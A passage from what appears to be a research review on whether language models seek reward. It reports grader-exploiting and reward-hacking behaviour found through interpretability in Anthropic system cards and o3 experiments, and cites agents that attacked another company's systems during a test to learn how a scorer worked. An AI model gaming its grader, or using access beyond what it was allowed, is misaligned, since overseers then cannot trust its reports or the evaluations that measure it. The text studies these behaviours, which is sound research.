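- The trend comes from a single training run of a single model.

More capable models may also notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they would act on it.

The results fit terminal and instrumental reward-seeking equally well. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models are probably closer to the terminal kind. It also proposes telling the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader's power. An instrumental reward-seeker should stop trying to satisfy a grader that can no longer affect its long-term goal, while a terminal one should keep trying. Nobody has yet reported such a test.

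### Signs of the grader inside the network

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked inside the networks for reasoning about graders. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an early version of the model adding a post to a scheduling tool. Nothing in the task mentioned grading, but the model wrote out a list of what "the grader probably checks". Anthropic found no clear cases of such explicit reasoning in the finished model.

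To look for cases that the model didn't write down, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. It applied the tool to fifty randomly chosen points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. In 0.5% of the episodes, including ones whose prompts mentioned grading, the model seemed to be adapting its work to exploit the grader. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates, partly because another AI model judged the descriptions.

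These tools can produce false findings, and the study of random networks showed how easily a method can find a meaningless pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, adds other evidence. The researchers examined a different version of that model, so the finished one may behave differently. They sorted its coding tasks by how easily a model could exploit the grader. Awareness of the grader was more common in the tasks that were easier to exploit, where it increased during training. Most of it was a passive expectation of a grade, with no sign of a plan to exploit anyone. A second method, simple probes, gave higher readings in the same tasks and episodes, but a third, sparse autoencoders, did not detect the awareness.

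Anthropic then tested whether this awareness made a difference. The researchers recorded the network's activity on the words "The Assistant is writing code:" and on similar sentences that added a grader or described the assistant as exploiting one. The difference between the recordings gave them a direction that represented the grader. They suppressed this direction while the model worked, but weakly enough to barely reduce the quality of its writing.

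The model then presented fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct and announced less often that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when the suppressed direction came from the most specific description of exploiting a grader. The researchers didn't measure other effects, but the changes they saw were mainly in how the model presented its work. The content of its solutions seemed mostly unaffected, and they saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

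This evidence nearly shows that training preserved an internal state because of what the state did. The state became more common during training, and suppressing it reduced the reward. Researchers would still have to suppress it at several earlier stages of training and show that the loss of reward was large enough to explain why the state became more common.

Awareness of a grader was low in transcripts of the model's everyday use inside Anthropic. That suggests a model might behave differently after training, but awareness may not be the main reason. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like everyday use, the three habits became less common while awareness fell only modestly. Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic measured awareness of a grader, not reward-seeking itself. A model can be aware that its answer will be graded without aiming for a high grade. The suppression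 experiment shows that awareness influenced some of the model's habits, but it doesn't show how the model would act if the grader rewarded something the developers didn't want.

### Is reward the target after all?

Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's computations without necessarily becoming its aim. These experiments are consistent with that account of how training works, since the same kind of update produced both a mouse that goes after cheese and a late o3 checkpoint that often does what it thinks the grader wants. But we can no longer assume that a language model won't pursue reward just because reward only adjusts its parameters. Unlike Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, a language model has read about graders before reinforcement learning begins. It can try to please a grader early in training, and training can strengthen that behavior if it works, as Turner came to accept.

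Christiano's side of that debate would also predict the o3 results. There is some evidence of similar motives outside planned experiments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems during a test seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

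These results don't show that reward is the only thing these models want, or the thing they want most. Turner's reward optimizer would give up the task to get reward, but most of the experiments with o3 didn't require a choice between the two. A model can write a correct program with either kind of quotation mark, and the model that broke its promise was trying to finish its assignment. The request for an odd number came closer to requiring that choice, since the model gave up the task to please the grader, but that was a selected example. The fitness-seekers that Redwood Research describes, some of which want influence rather than reward, might also have sided with the grader in these tests.

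Imagine one model that wants to do what its developers intend and another that wants whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, and both models know it, they can take the same actions and earn the same rewards. Researchers can't tell them apart from the reward record. An ordinary test doesn't help either, because the reward-seeker may assume that the test is graded too. Researchers could test the mouse by moving the cheese, but to test these models they have to change what the model believes the grader wants, either indirectly or by finding the internal state that represents this belief and changing it directly.

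If the trend in o3 appeared in many other training runs, developers could still use the amount and kind of reinforcement learning a new model had received to help estimate how likely it was to seek reward. But to establish that pattern, they would first have to measure reward-seeking in the model from each run by one of these methods.
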